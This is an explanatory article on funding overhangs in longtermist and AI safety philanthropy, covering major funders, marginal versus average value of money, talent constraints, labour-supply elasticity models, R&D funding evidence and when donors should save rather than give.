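# Funding overhang in longtermist work: why extra money can add little now and still be valuable

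## Longtermist funding and the value of one more dollar

A charitable field has a funding overhang when the money available for good projects clearly exceeds what the people able to carry them out can use. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They use it mainly for longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future, chiefly by lowering the risk that humanity dies out or suffers a collapse from which it never recovers. In a field with an overhang, one more dollar adds little to this year's work, but it may still be valuable.

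### What the money is for

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as roughly the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. They have in mind thousands or even millions of years, whereas most long-term planning about climate or poverty looks no more than a century ahead. The usual argument for longtermism is based on how many people could live in the future. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives about 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing them all by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Many philosophers reject at least one of the argument's premises, but someone who accepts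 them all will want to spend money on reducing this risk before almost anything else, at least at first.

Bostrom also gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. A war that left survivors but no prospect of ever rebuilding would therefore count. Bostrom expects most of the danger to come from new technology rather than from asteroids or volcanoes, and many longtermists now put artificial intelligence at the top of the list. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than longtermists believe, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better uses of the same money. Debates about an overhang mostly assume that longtermist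 work is worth doing and concern what money can do for it.

AI safety, the largest part of longtermist work, tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because a system pursues aims that nobody intended. It includes technical research on how models behave and how to control them, as well as work on laws and company practice. Some of this work is done at nonprofits such as METR, which tests what new models can do, and some by academics or independent researchers living on small grants. Many other people work on safety teams inside AI companies. The companies pay for these teams, so donors don't have to, but the companies recruit from the same small pool of people as everyone else.

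Much of the field's money, and most of its vocabulary for discussing money, came through effective altruism. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines this as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the findings. Seventeen people chose the name in December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement also funds malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals, so longtermist work competes within it with causes whose results are much easier to measure. Thinking in units of resources naturally raises the question of what the next unit would add, which effective altruists have debated at length.

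### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has no staff. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that Tuna chairs, investigates causes and recommends the grants. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began working on AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna by Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), puts the couple's giving at more than $5 billion across all causes. Tuna describes the AI safety grants as paying for tests of what the most advanced models can do, for technical and policy safeguards, and for bringing new people into the field. Grants of the last kind use money to address the shortage of people.

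Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a panel of recommenders advises on each round. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and an expected total of $34.92 million, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). For 2026, SFF estimated between $20 million and $40 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund works on a smaller scale. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, takes donations from anyone, and makes grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors and directs their donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Longview among the advisers available to people who want to give large sums to AI safety. Transformer is a news site that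 Coefficient funds.

One big funder, the FTX Future Fund, no longer exists. It belonged to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up effective altruism. The fund opened in February 2022 with plans to distribute at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, that year. It had made about $100 million in grants when FTX collapsed that November, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team resigned together and warned in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

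### The next dollar and the average dollar

Take an imaginary research charity. Its first $1 million a year pays the founder and a handful of experienced researchers who already wanted to work there, on the questions they think matter most. With the second and third million it hires people who need more supervision, and it moves on to the next-best questions. By the fifth it is advertising posts for months without finding a suitable applicant, and much of the money goes on better offices and higher pay for the staff it already has. Counting its output in useful studies a year, the figures might run like this:

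| Yearly budget | Studies added by the last $1 million | Total studies | Average per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $2 million | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| $3 million | 5 | 23 | 7.7 |
| $4 million | 3 | 26 | 6.5 |
| $5 million | 1 | 27 | 5.4 |

The marginal value of money is what one more unit of it would add, while the average value is the total result divided by everything spent. This charity produced 27 studies for $5 million, an average of about five per million, but a further million would buy one more at best. Economists call the decline in the second column diminishing returns, and it is normal for any organisation that does its best projects first. The charity does a great deal of good in total, but its quality is a poor guide to what a new gift will do.

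The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders to specify the marginal value of funding each organisation. An excellent charity with ample funds can therefore rightly rank below an average one that has no money left.

The same point applies to a whole cause. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) observes that the standard case for longtermism estimates the value of reducing existential risk at or near the current margin, and leaves open how fast that value would fall if far more money arrived. The argument allows that spending 2% of world GDP on these risks might use up the opportunities, after which more money would do more good helping people alive now. That would be around two trillion dollars a year, far more than donors spend on the cause. People who say that longtermist work has an overhang are making a different claim, that returns fall much sooner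 because there are too few people to do the work, rather than too few problems to work on.

The marginal value of a gift also depends on what other donors would do. A gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives the imaginary charity its first million dollars, which funds ten studies. If Good Ventures would otherwise have given that million, the charity would have produced the studies anyway, and the gift's effect is to leave Good Ventures with a million dollars to spend on something else. That may be better or worse than the ten studies, and the donor usually won't know which.

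Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, considers a more modest case, in which a donor's local knowledge lets them find a good project with little effort. If somebody else would have funded it, the donor has saved that person the work of investigating. But matching money to projects is hard, so perhaps nobody else would have, and Cotton-Barratt notes that the donor has then funded a project that would have gone unfunded.

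### Short of money, short of people

*Constraints on effective altruism*, another entry on the Forum, explains the terms "talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" with two invented organisations, each with ten staff and each wanting to grow. Organisation A is talent-constrained. It has $5 million a year but has been trying to hire for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B is funding-constrained. It has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, so it can't afford to hire the several able people who have written asking for jobs. Another million dollars would let B hire them but would change little at A.

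Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gave a sharper test in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). The test compares adding one paid worker of a given kind with adding money equal to the worker's salary. If the worker would produce much more progress, the cause is short of that kind of talent. One way to find out is to ask the people in charge what they would trade. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much yearly funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two of the professors named figures in the millions. Four answers to a hypothetical question are thin evidence, and Todd granted that there were many complications, but the answers are far above a researcher's salary.

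Neither adjective has a sharp boundary. With enough money, an employer can always get more staff, by offering unusually high pay or by waiting while somebody learns the job. So "talent-constrained" means that getting staff takes a lot of money and time, and how much it must take before the word applies is a matter of taste. Most organisations fall somewhere between A and B, and many causes are short of both money and people. "Talent" is also too coarse a word, as 80,000 Hours came to think. Its later *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* argues that fields lack specific skills, and rarely talent in general. A charity can have many good applicants for a junior post and nobody who could run a team.

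### Where the word came from

An extra $100,000 mattered a lot to effective altruism in its early years. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that around 2012 there were interested people but hardly any money among them, and that early salaries at 80,000 Hours were about £15,000 a year.

By November 2015 Todd thought that people had become scarcer than money, and that the gap would widen. Many members of the movement were "earning to give", or taking highly paid jobs in order to donate, and most of them were early in their careers. Todd expected their donations to rise about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy, which might eventually have $8 billion to spend, planned to increase its grants from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. Todd found nothing that would increase the number of people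 able to do the work at a similar rate.

AI safety was one example. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. 80,000 Hours reported that other funders, including billionaires, wanted to pay for safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. Todd thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. The report about unnamed billionaires is hearsay, but the $1 million is stronger evidence, because Open Philanthropy expected to have billions to give and still judged that so little was needed after reviewing the remaining proposals.

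Todd also attributed some of the reluctance to certain funders' doubts that anyone could make progress on the research at all. More job applicants would not by themselves lead those funders to spend more. The situation also varied by cause, and charities campaigning against factory farming had keen volunteers but too little money to hire them.

The 2015 article described this in terms of "talent gaps". In July 2021, Todd returned to the argument in an article for 80,000 Hours and described it as a prediction of a funding "overhang". The overhang now looked larger than before, with roughly $46 billion committed to effective altruism and about 7,400 active members. Todd thought it existed in longtermist work and in efforts to build the movement, but was less sure that global health had one. The word caught on, but a year later Todd argued against the term in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*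 and conceded having helped to spread it.

In the 2021 article, Todd concluded that people early in their careers should seriously consider other options before choosing to earn to give. But he also denied that surplus money is wasted, and still thought some people should earn to give. These views seem to conflict. If longtermist work as a whole resembles the imaginary charity at its fifth million, with its bills already paid and jobs unfilled, then a new donor's dollar buys almost nothing now.

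## How money and people combine to produce work

Money adds to this year's work only if it brings in someone who would otherwise have done something else, or helps the people already there do more. Owen Cotton-Barratt's July 2022 post *What I mean by "funding overhang"* explains the first effect with a simple model. Each year, some people come forward to do projects and donors offer some amount of money to pay for them. A matching process then pairs the people with the money to produce work.

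Matching covers all the steps that get willing people into paid jobs, such as advertising, interviews, grant decisions and finding suitable roles. It is never perfect, so a field can have unspent money and unemployed researchers in the same year. Even so, the effect of adding one more person or one more dollar depends mostly on whether people or money is scarcer.

### Balance, labour overhang and funding overhang

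When people and money are roughly in balance, more of either produces more work. Extra money lets organisations hire reasonable candidates who had just missed out, or attracts newcomers to the field. Extra people compete for the existing jobs, so some of the less talented lose out. Pay may also fall, which would let the same budget employ more people.

In a labour overhang, there are many more qualified people than donors can support, and most of them do other work instead. Suppose 100 qualified researchers apply to a field that can pay for 20, and employers pick the best. One more applicant adds nothing unless they are good enough to displace the twentieth-best researcher, and then the field gains only the difference between the two people's output. Funding for one more salary would let employers hire the twenty-first-best researcher as well. Doubling the budget wouldn't double output, though,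 because the best people already had jobs. If the top 20 produce ten units of work each and the next 20 produce five each, output rises from 200 to 300.

Cotton-Barratt thinks many academic fields are in this state, with heavy competition for PhD places and then for professorships. American biomedicine seems to be one of them. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that about three-quarters of the field's postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) found academic jobs in the 1970s. There were more postdocs in the 2000s, and no more than 20 to 30% of them could expect a position in academic research.

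A funding overhang is the reverse. Suppose donors could pay for 100 researchers, but there are only 20 qualified people. Money for another salary would stay in the bank or go to another cause. If another qualified researcher came along, they would get a job without displacing anybody, and the field would gain all of their work. More money can still raise salaries, which may attract a few more people. Cotton-Barratt judged in 2022 that longtermist work had been in roughly this state for some time, though not ten years earlier.

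In a comment on Benjamin Todd's post *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Cotton-Barratt said that the word "overhang" suggests the elasticity of work with funding is very low. If a 1% rise in spending on a field increases the work done by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Cotton-Barratt described some key work as "barely funding constrained at all", meaning that more money would increase it very little this year. The size of the increase depends on how people respond to higher pay.

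### What one more worker costs

Let w be yearly pay and L the number of workers in the field. Higher pay attracts more people. The labour-supply elasticity, written η (the Greek letter eta), is the percentage by which L grows when w rises by 1%. The simplest formula with this property is

L = A × w^η

where A is a constant that measures the size of the pool, or how many people would do the work at a given level of pay. If everyone earns the same and the field spends money on nothing but pay, total spending S is

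S = w × L = A × w^(1+η)

Solving this for pay gives w = (S/A)^(1/(1+η)). Putting that into the first formula gives the number of workers that a budget will support:

L = A^(1/(1+η)) × S^(η/(1+η))

So L is proportional to S^(η/(1+η)), and 1% more spending increases the number of workers by about η/(1+η) per cent. If all workers are equally productive, η/(1+η) is also the elasticity of work with respect to funding.

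The cost of one more worker has two parts. The newcomer's own pay is w. To attract the newcomer, however, employers have to raise pay for everybody. One extra worker enlarges the workforce by a fraction 1/L, which takes a rise in pay of 1/(ηL), or w/(ηL) dollars each. All L existing workers receive the rise, which comes to w/η between them. One more worker therefore costs

w + w/η = w(1 + 1/η)

Suppose a field employs 100 people at $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million, and η is 0.2. Raising pay by 10%, to $220,000, attracts about 2% more people, so the field now employs 102 people at a total of $22.4 million. The two extra people have added $2.4 million to the total, or about $1.2 million each. Only $440,000 of that goes to them, and the other $2 million goes to the 100 people who were already working there. The formula gives the same cost per extra person, since $200,000 × (1 + 5) is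 $1.2 million.

The elasticity of work with funding is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. If donors raised spending by 10%, they would get about 1.6% more work, so this field is barely funding-constrained. Other values of η give very different results for the same 100 people:

| η | Elasticity of work with funding | Cost of one more worker | Extra workers if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | No upper limit | Almost none |
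| 0.2 | 0.17 | $1.2 million | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | $600,000 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $400,000 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | $267,000 | 68 |
| Very large | Close to 1 | $200,000 | Almost 100 |

When η is very large, a tiny rise in pay attracts many people, so hiring another worker costs little more than that worker's salary, and the amount of work grows roughly in proportion to spending. A labour overhang is an example, because qualified people are already waiting for jobs at current pay. When η is close to zero, nobody new joins at any realistic salary, and extra money only raises existing workers' pay.

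The same algebra shows how much an extra person adds. If the pool A grows by 1% and spending stays the same, the number of workers grows by about 1/(1+η) per cent. With η at 0.2, one more willing person adds about 0.83 of a worker. The gain is less than one because pay falls slightly as the pool grows, and a few people leave. In a funding overhang, donors have money to spare and could keep pay from falling, so each extra person would add close to one worker.

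The 0.2 is an assumption for this example, and the $1.2 million also depends heavily on equal pay. If an employer could offer $220,000 to each of the two newcomers and nothing extra to anyone else, the two would cost $440,000 in total. Funders can do this to some extent with grants to individuals. Organisations find it harder, because staff tend to find out what their colleagues earn and object if new arrivals earn more for the same job. The true cost is probably between the two figures.

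If each extra worker costs anything near $1.2 million, a donor has a good reason to wait. Donors could keep raising salaries until they had spent all their money, but they would get little for it, so money in a funding overhang mostly goes unspent.

An organisation can easily misjudge η from its own hiring. Suppose one employer has ten of the field's 100 workers, raises pay by 10% and hires five people from other employers in the field. Its staff has grown by half, and its director may reasonably say that money solved the staffing problem, but the field still has 100 workers.

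### Research budgets and researchers' pay

Governments have faced a similar problem for decades, since they fund a great deal of research and scientists take years to train. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, to compare American government spending on research and development (R&D) with scientists' wages. Wages rose significantly with government spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and Goolsbee argued that the supply of R&D workers responds so little to wages that a significant part of any increase in spending goes to higher pay.

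Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high, which would put the true effect at 67 to 77% of those estimates. In the example with η at 0.2, assuming that every extra dollar bought extra work would give an estimate six times the true effect. The comparison is rough, because R&D budgets also pay for things other than labour, but it suggests that American science lost a much smaller share of its extra money to higher pay than the field in the example did.

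AI safety could be better or worse placed than American physics. The field is small and new, and few people have much experience in it, so more experienced people may be hard to find quickly. But because it is small, it can recruit from much larger neighbouring fields, such as machine learning, which physics as a whole can't do to the same extent.

Goolsbee also found that even employers who received no government money had to pay scientists more, so they could afford less research. Economists call this crowding out. A large grant to one AI safety organisation could similarly raise costs for the others.

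Studies of individual firms can easily miss this effect because they usually compare firms that received a subsidy with firms that did not. If the subsidy raises scientists' wages across the market, both groups pay more and the comparison shows no difference. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, gives this as a reason to take Goolsbee's national figures seriously, even though many studies of firms find that subsidies work well.

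There is also good evidence on the other side. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, so they used predicted changes in defence R&D, which depend less on how well a given industry's research is going. A 10% increase in government-financed R&D led to 4.3% more privately financed R&D in the same industry or firm. Their analysis of wages and employment suggested that the firms had hired more R&D workers, not just paid existing ones more.

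These findings can be reconciled because the supply of workers is more elastic for a firm than for an industry, and more elastic for an industry than for a country. A French firm can hire engineers from other firms, and an industry can hire them from other industries, but a country has fewer places to look, at least until more people immigrate or finish their training. Estimating η for longtermist work therefore requires first deciding how widely its employers can recruit.

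A Dutch tax scheme pays part of the wages of R&D workers. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) followed firms from 1997 to 2004. When the share of the wage covered by the scheme rose by 10%, R&D wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. (This elasticity of 0.2 describes how pay responds to a subsidy and is unrelated to the η of 0.2 in the example.) If better pay had gradually drawn many more people into Dutch research, the effect on wages would probably have shrunk over time, but it didn't. However, eight years is a short time to train new engineers, and workers may also have bargained for a share of the subsidy whether or not they were scarce.

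### Computers, laboratories and other equipment

Salaries are only part of what research costs. Staff at the US Congressional Budget Office estimate that 54% of federal spending on nondefence R&D pays for labour and the other 46% for equipment, supplies, buildings and the like (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*). In AI safety, the equivalent of laboratory equipment is often computing time. Suppliers can usually provide more of these inputs without a steep rise in price, so extra money can pay for them even when it can't pay for more staff.

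The equipment produces more research only if the existing researchers can use it. Suppose first that they can't, and that every researcher needs a fixed $170,000 of equipment a year on top of a $200,000 salary, which is about the same split as in the federal figures. With η at 0.2, one more researcher now costs $1.37 million, while the average researcher costs $370,000. The elasticity of work with respect to funding is the average cost divided by the cost of one more researcher, or 0.27.

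Now suppose that better equipment lets the same researchers do more. Say that 1% more labour adds 0.54% to the work, that 1% more equipment adds 0.46%, and that the field always splits its budget between them in these proportions. If spending rises by 1%, equipment grows by 1% and the workforce by only 0.17%. Work then grows by 0.46% plus 0.54 × 0.17%, or about 0.55%. The shortage of people is as bad as before, but extra money adds about three times as much work as it did when salaries were the only expense.

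Within a field, extra money may help some work much more than other work. Somebody running experiments on large AI models might finish several times as many with a bigger computing budget, while somebody advising a government on regulation probably would not get much from one. A field with a funding overhang for staff therefore doesn't necessarily have one for everything the staff use.

### The hiring bar

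In the formulas, all workers are equally good. Max Clarke, commenting on Cotton-Barratt's post, called the quality of talent the "elephant" it had left out. Employers have a hiring bar, an implicit minimum level of skill and knowledge of the field that varies by job, and they leave a post empty if no one meets it. Clarke pointed out that more people reduce a funding overhang only if they are above the bar.

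So L in the formulas must be the number of people above the bar, and η must describe how that number responds to pay. An organisation might raise a salary, receive twice as many applications, and still find nobody to hire. The supply of applicants would then be very elastic, but the supply of workers above the bar would be almost fixed. For the same reason, a long list of rejected applicants does not show that a field is short of money.

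An organisation may leave a post empty even when it has the money to fill it, because new staff need supervision and supervisors are often the scarcest people of all. Suppose a senior researcher produces ten studies a year. A new hire would produce one study a year but take up a fifth of the senior researcher's time, reducing the senior researcher's output by two studies. The organisation would then produce one study fewer each year, even if the new hire worked for free. Employers also have reason to be cautious because weak or careless research can mislead other people.

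Cotton-Barratt agreed with Clarke, but thought that the bar had a lot to do with how much context people had, as well as with innate ability, and that it also depended on finding the right role for each person. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this changed the concept of a funding overhang, and that seems right. But it does affect how far anyone should trust a claim that an overhang exists, because the number of qualified people depends partly on employers' judgement. Employers who set the bar too high will report a shortage of people that they have partly caused. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a real shortage, and the employers may not know either, since they never see how the people they rejected would have done.

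Different jobs also have different bars. Using payment records from American universities, Campbell and colleagues estimate that when research grants lead to more jobs, 28% of the additional people are faculty, 41% research staff (including laboratory aides and administrators as well as scientists) and 12% other staff, and the rest are students and postdocs. Universities may find some of these people within weeks and look for others for years, so a single value of η for a whole field is an average that might not describe any job in it.

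### Training people takes time

Some people below the hiring bar this year could be above it in a few years. If Cotton-Barratt is right that the bar is largely about context, people can acquire what they lack by working in the field, and money can help them do so. Van Reenen similarly argues that the supply of R&D workers in general isn't completely fixed, especially in a country that accepts immigrants, but can be hard to increase in the short run.

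η is larger over longer periods. Suppose it is 0.2 over one year and 2 over ten years. The elasticity of work with respect to funding is then 0.17 over one year and 0.67 over ten, and the cost of an extra worker falls from $1.2 million to $300,000. These values are also invented, but the same field can be barely constrained by funding this year and still respond well to money over a decade.

One way to get more people is to persuade experienced scientists to change subject, but this is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, offered money for particular topics. Getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of funding. A move from mainstream machine learning into AI safety might be a bigger change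 than most of those. But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. High switching costs alone therefore don't show that the money is badly spent.

Training new people is slower, but it enlarges the pool. In the formulas it raises A, so more people will do the work at any given level of pay. Van Reenen argues that a larger supply of researchers also lowers the cost of research for everyone who employs them. The benefit shrinks if the new researchers are much worse than the existing ones, or if many of them leave for other kinds of work. In one encouraging example, Finland rapidly expanded its technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and people who grew up near one became more likely to be engineers. In research that Van Reenen describes, Toivanen and Väänänen found that setting up three such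 universities led on average to about 20% more US patents by Finnish inventors.

Campbell and colleagues separate these effects in their model of federal spending. An increase in funding first draws people into research from other jobs. The only direct evidence they know of, from Fieldhouse and Mertens, shows the number of researchers peaking about five years after an increase in funding and returning to its starting level after about ten. The extra spending had also disappeared by then, which suggests that the additional jobs last only about as long as the money. Education takes longer to have an effect, but that effect continues for the rest of a researcher's career. Campbell and colleagues count only the improvement. If somebody would have been a researcher anyway, and funding allows them to get a doctorate first, the gain is the difference between a researcher with a doctorate and one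 without.

### When the money arrives all at once

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the NIH's yearly budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs in American biomedical laboratories grew rapidly in those years, while the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run the laboratories, barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. The gap was smaller in a broader count of the life sciences, where postdocs increased by 18% and full-time senior faculty by 13%.

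Freeman and Van Reenen had trouble finding clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999. They also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one, and found that the grant made only a small difference to how much they published. This evidence is inconclusive because nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, the papers may have become better rather than more numerous, and some of the scientists who missed a grant may have found money elsewhere.

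Biomedicine had plenty of postdocs who wanted to run their own laboratories, so this wasn't a funding overhang of the kind Cotton-Barratt has in mind. Freeman and Van Reenen mostly blame the speed of the increase. They assume that disruption grows faster than the size of the change, so that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. In many economic models, disruption rises with the square of the change. Adding 50 researchers in a single year would then cause 50 × 50, or 2,500, units of disruption, while adding ten a year for five years would cause 5 × 100, or 500.

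The trouble got worse after 2003, when the budget almost stopped growing. By 2007 inflation had reduced its real value to 6.6% below the 2004 level. By then the doubling had brought many more young scientists into the field, and they needed grants too. Established scientists submitted 16,325 applications for the NIH's main research grant in 2003 and 19,822 in 2006, while the number of awards to them fell from 5,730 to 4,677. Their success rate dropped from 35% to 24%, and that of first-time applicants from about 21% to 15%. A donor who pays to train researchers for a field that is short of them could cause the same problem if there is no money left to employ them when they are ready.

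## Why money that buys little now can still be worth having

Giving money to a field can still be worthwhile even if it would hardly increase the field's work this year. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued this on 11 July 2022 in a comment under *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, where he distinguished two quantities. The first, which we can call the immediate value of money, is the good done by spending one more dollar now to get more work done now. The second is its overall value, the good the dollar does all things considered, including whatever it does if its owner saves it or sends it elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt didn't mind people treating the immediate value as zero for some key longtermist work in 2022, but he firmly objected to their treating the overall value as zero.

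Extra money can be valuable even when it buys little now, because donors can save it for later. If a donor spends nothing in 2026, the money is still there in 2027, usually with some interest. Working time can't be saved this way, so if a researcher spends 2026 doing something else, the field loses that year of research for good.

Money can also do more good now than later. Suppose a dollar would do one unit of good now, because able people are waiting for salaries, but only 0.2 units in three years, because much richer donors will have arrived by then. A donor could borrow a dollar at 8% interest, give it away at once, and repay $1.26 three years later out of money meant for later gifts. Those gifts would have done about 0.25 units of good, so borrowing produces a net gain of about 0.75 units. Cotton-Barratt mentions borrowing to give only as something that would make sense in a different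 world. By 2026 some people thought it already made sense. *we need unhobbled donors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that employees of the AI company Anthropic could borrow against their future giving.

### What happens to money the field can't use yet

In *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, Cotton-Barratt's most robust reason for thinking extra money still helps is that someone will save it and spend it in a later year. Longtermist donors already hold money that they have committed to the cause but are saving for later. An overhang probably won't last forever, and once it ends, an extra dollar will matter again.

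A funding overhang can end while funders still hold a lot of money. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and wants it to last about twenty years, so it spends $500 million a year. If good projects needing $800 million turn up one year, the foundation will turn some of them down, and another donor's money could help fund those even though the foundation still has billions. The amount of money funders hold is therefore weak evidence of an overhang unless one also knows how fast they plan to spend it.

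A donor can also move the money to another area. Cotton-Barratt's example of an area with an overhang is hiring alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) into well-run organisations. Another useful area may be able to absorb a lot of money, even if each new person hired there does less good. A dollar is then worth at least the good it would do there.

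A gift to a project that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded still does some good, because Good Ventures can save its own money for later. Cotton-Barratt calls this a floor on how good it is to give. Making such a gift is also a simple way to defer to Good Ventures' judgement, but it is a poor choice for someone who thinks Good Ventures will spend the money badly, or who expects to manage it better themselves. The floor also depends on how Good Ventures uses the freed money, so if it spends that money on malaria nets, the gift has in effect bought malaria nets.

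Some funding gaps stay open because large funders can't see them. Donors with local knowledge can fill these now, so the immediate value of their money may be high even during an overhang. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has helped to assess grants, advises in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that the best places to give are where the donor has such knowledge. He thinks that the harder a project is to fit into big donors' formulas, the more excited a donor who knows it well should be. Large funders can see other gaps but can't fill them. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that billionaires have covered most of the obvious things in AI safety, but that some partisan organisations, and especially political candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

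### How much a saved dollar is worth

Suppose a donor invests a dollar for t years at a yearly return of r. Then

value of a saved dollar = (1 + r)^t × s × V

where V is the expected value of a dollar at time t, and s is the chance that the money survives until then and can still matter.

Let a dollar be worth 1 when money is scarce and good people are waiting for it. In an overhang it is worth only 0.05. The donor thinks there is a 40% chance that money will be scarce in three years and a 60% chance that the overhang will continue. So V is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.43. If the money has a one-in-ten chance each year of disappearing or becoming useless, s is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With a return of 5% a year, the saved dollar is worth

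1.05³ × 0.73 × 0.43 ≈ 0.36

That is about seven times the 0.05 the money would be worth if the donor spent it now. Spending now is better only if s is below about 10%, which would require a more than 50% chance of losing the money each year.

Investment returns contribute little to this, since the saved dollar would still be worth 0.31 without them. The 40% doesn't have to be right either, because with everything else the same, saving is better as long as the chance of scarcity is more than about 1%. The result does depend on how bad the overhang is today. The table varies only the value of a dollar spent now, which is also the value of a dollar spent in three years if money hasn't become scarce.

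| Value if spent now | Value if saved for three years | Spending now is better if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 74% |

In the bottom row the two choices are almost equal, and a slightly higher risk of loss would make spending the better one. So the case for saving is very strong when the overhang is severe but disappears when it is mild. Someone who overestimates the overhang will save too much. They might do so because employers report a shortage of people that their own high hiring bars have partly caused.

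The formula also undervalues saving in one respect, because it assumes that the donor spends the dollar after three years even if the overhang remains. The donor could instead keep waiting until money is scarce. If the odds were the same in every three-year period, this would make the dollar worth nearly 0.7 at the start. But the odds are unlikely to stay the same for decades, particularly in AI.

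Most of the disagreement about saving is about s. In *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Michael Dickens identifies three main reasons why a philanthropist's resources might become worthless: an existential catastrophe might happen first, someone such as a government might take the money, or its owner's values might drift, so that it pays for something the original donor wouldn't have wanted. Money can also be lost to ordinary bad luck or fraud, as it was for the grantees of FTX's fund. It can also outlast its purpose if the dangerous period passes before anyone spends it.

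### One hundred nanodooms

Cotton-Barratt's comment also suggests a figure for the overall value of money, 100 nanodooms averted for every $1 million. A nanodoom is a one-in-a-billion chance of existential catastrophe, so at that rate $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million. About eight billion people are alive today. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, $1 million saves about 800 present lives in expectation, or one for every $1,250. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, it would save a billion in expectation.

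This figure is a guess. Cotton-Barratt called it very rough and gave no derivation, and nobody can observe a change of one in ten million in the chance of something that has never happened. A figure ten times higher or lower would be just as hard to disprove. The estimate is at least modest, since at a constant rate, the whole $46 billion that Benjamin Todd counted as committed to effective altruism in 2021 would reduce the risk by a little under half a percentage point.

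The figure holds only if the money isn't significantly correlated with the other money that effective altruists will have in future. Correlated money is worth less because there is more of it when other donors are also rich and an extra dollar does less good. The saved-dollar formula doesn't account for this, since it multiplies the average return by the average value as if the two were unrelated.

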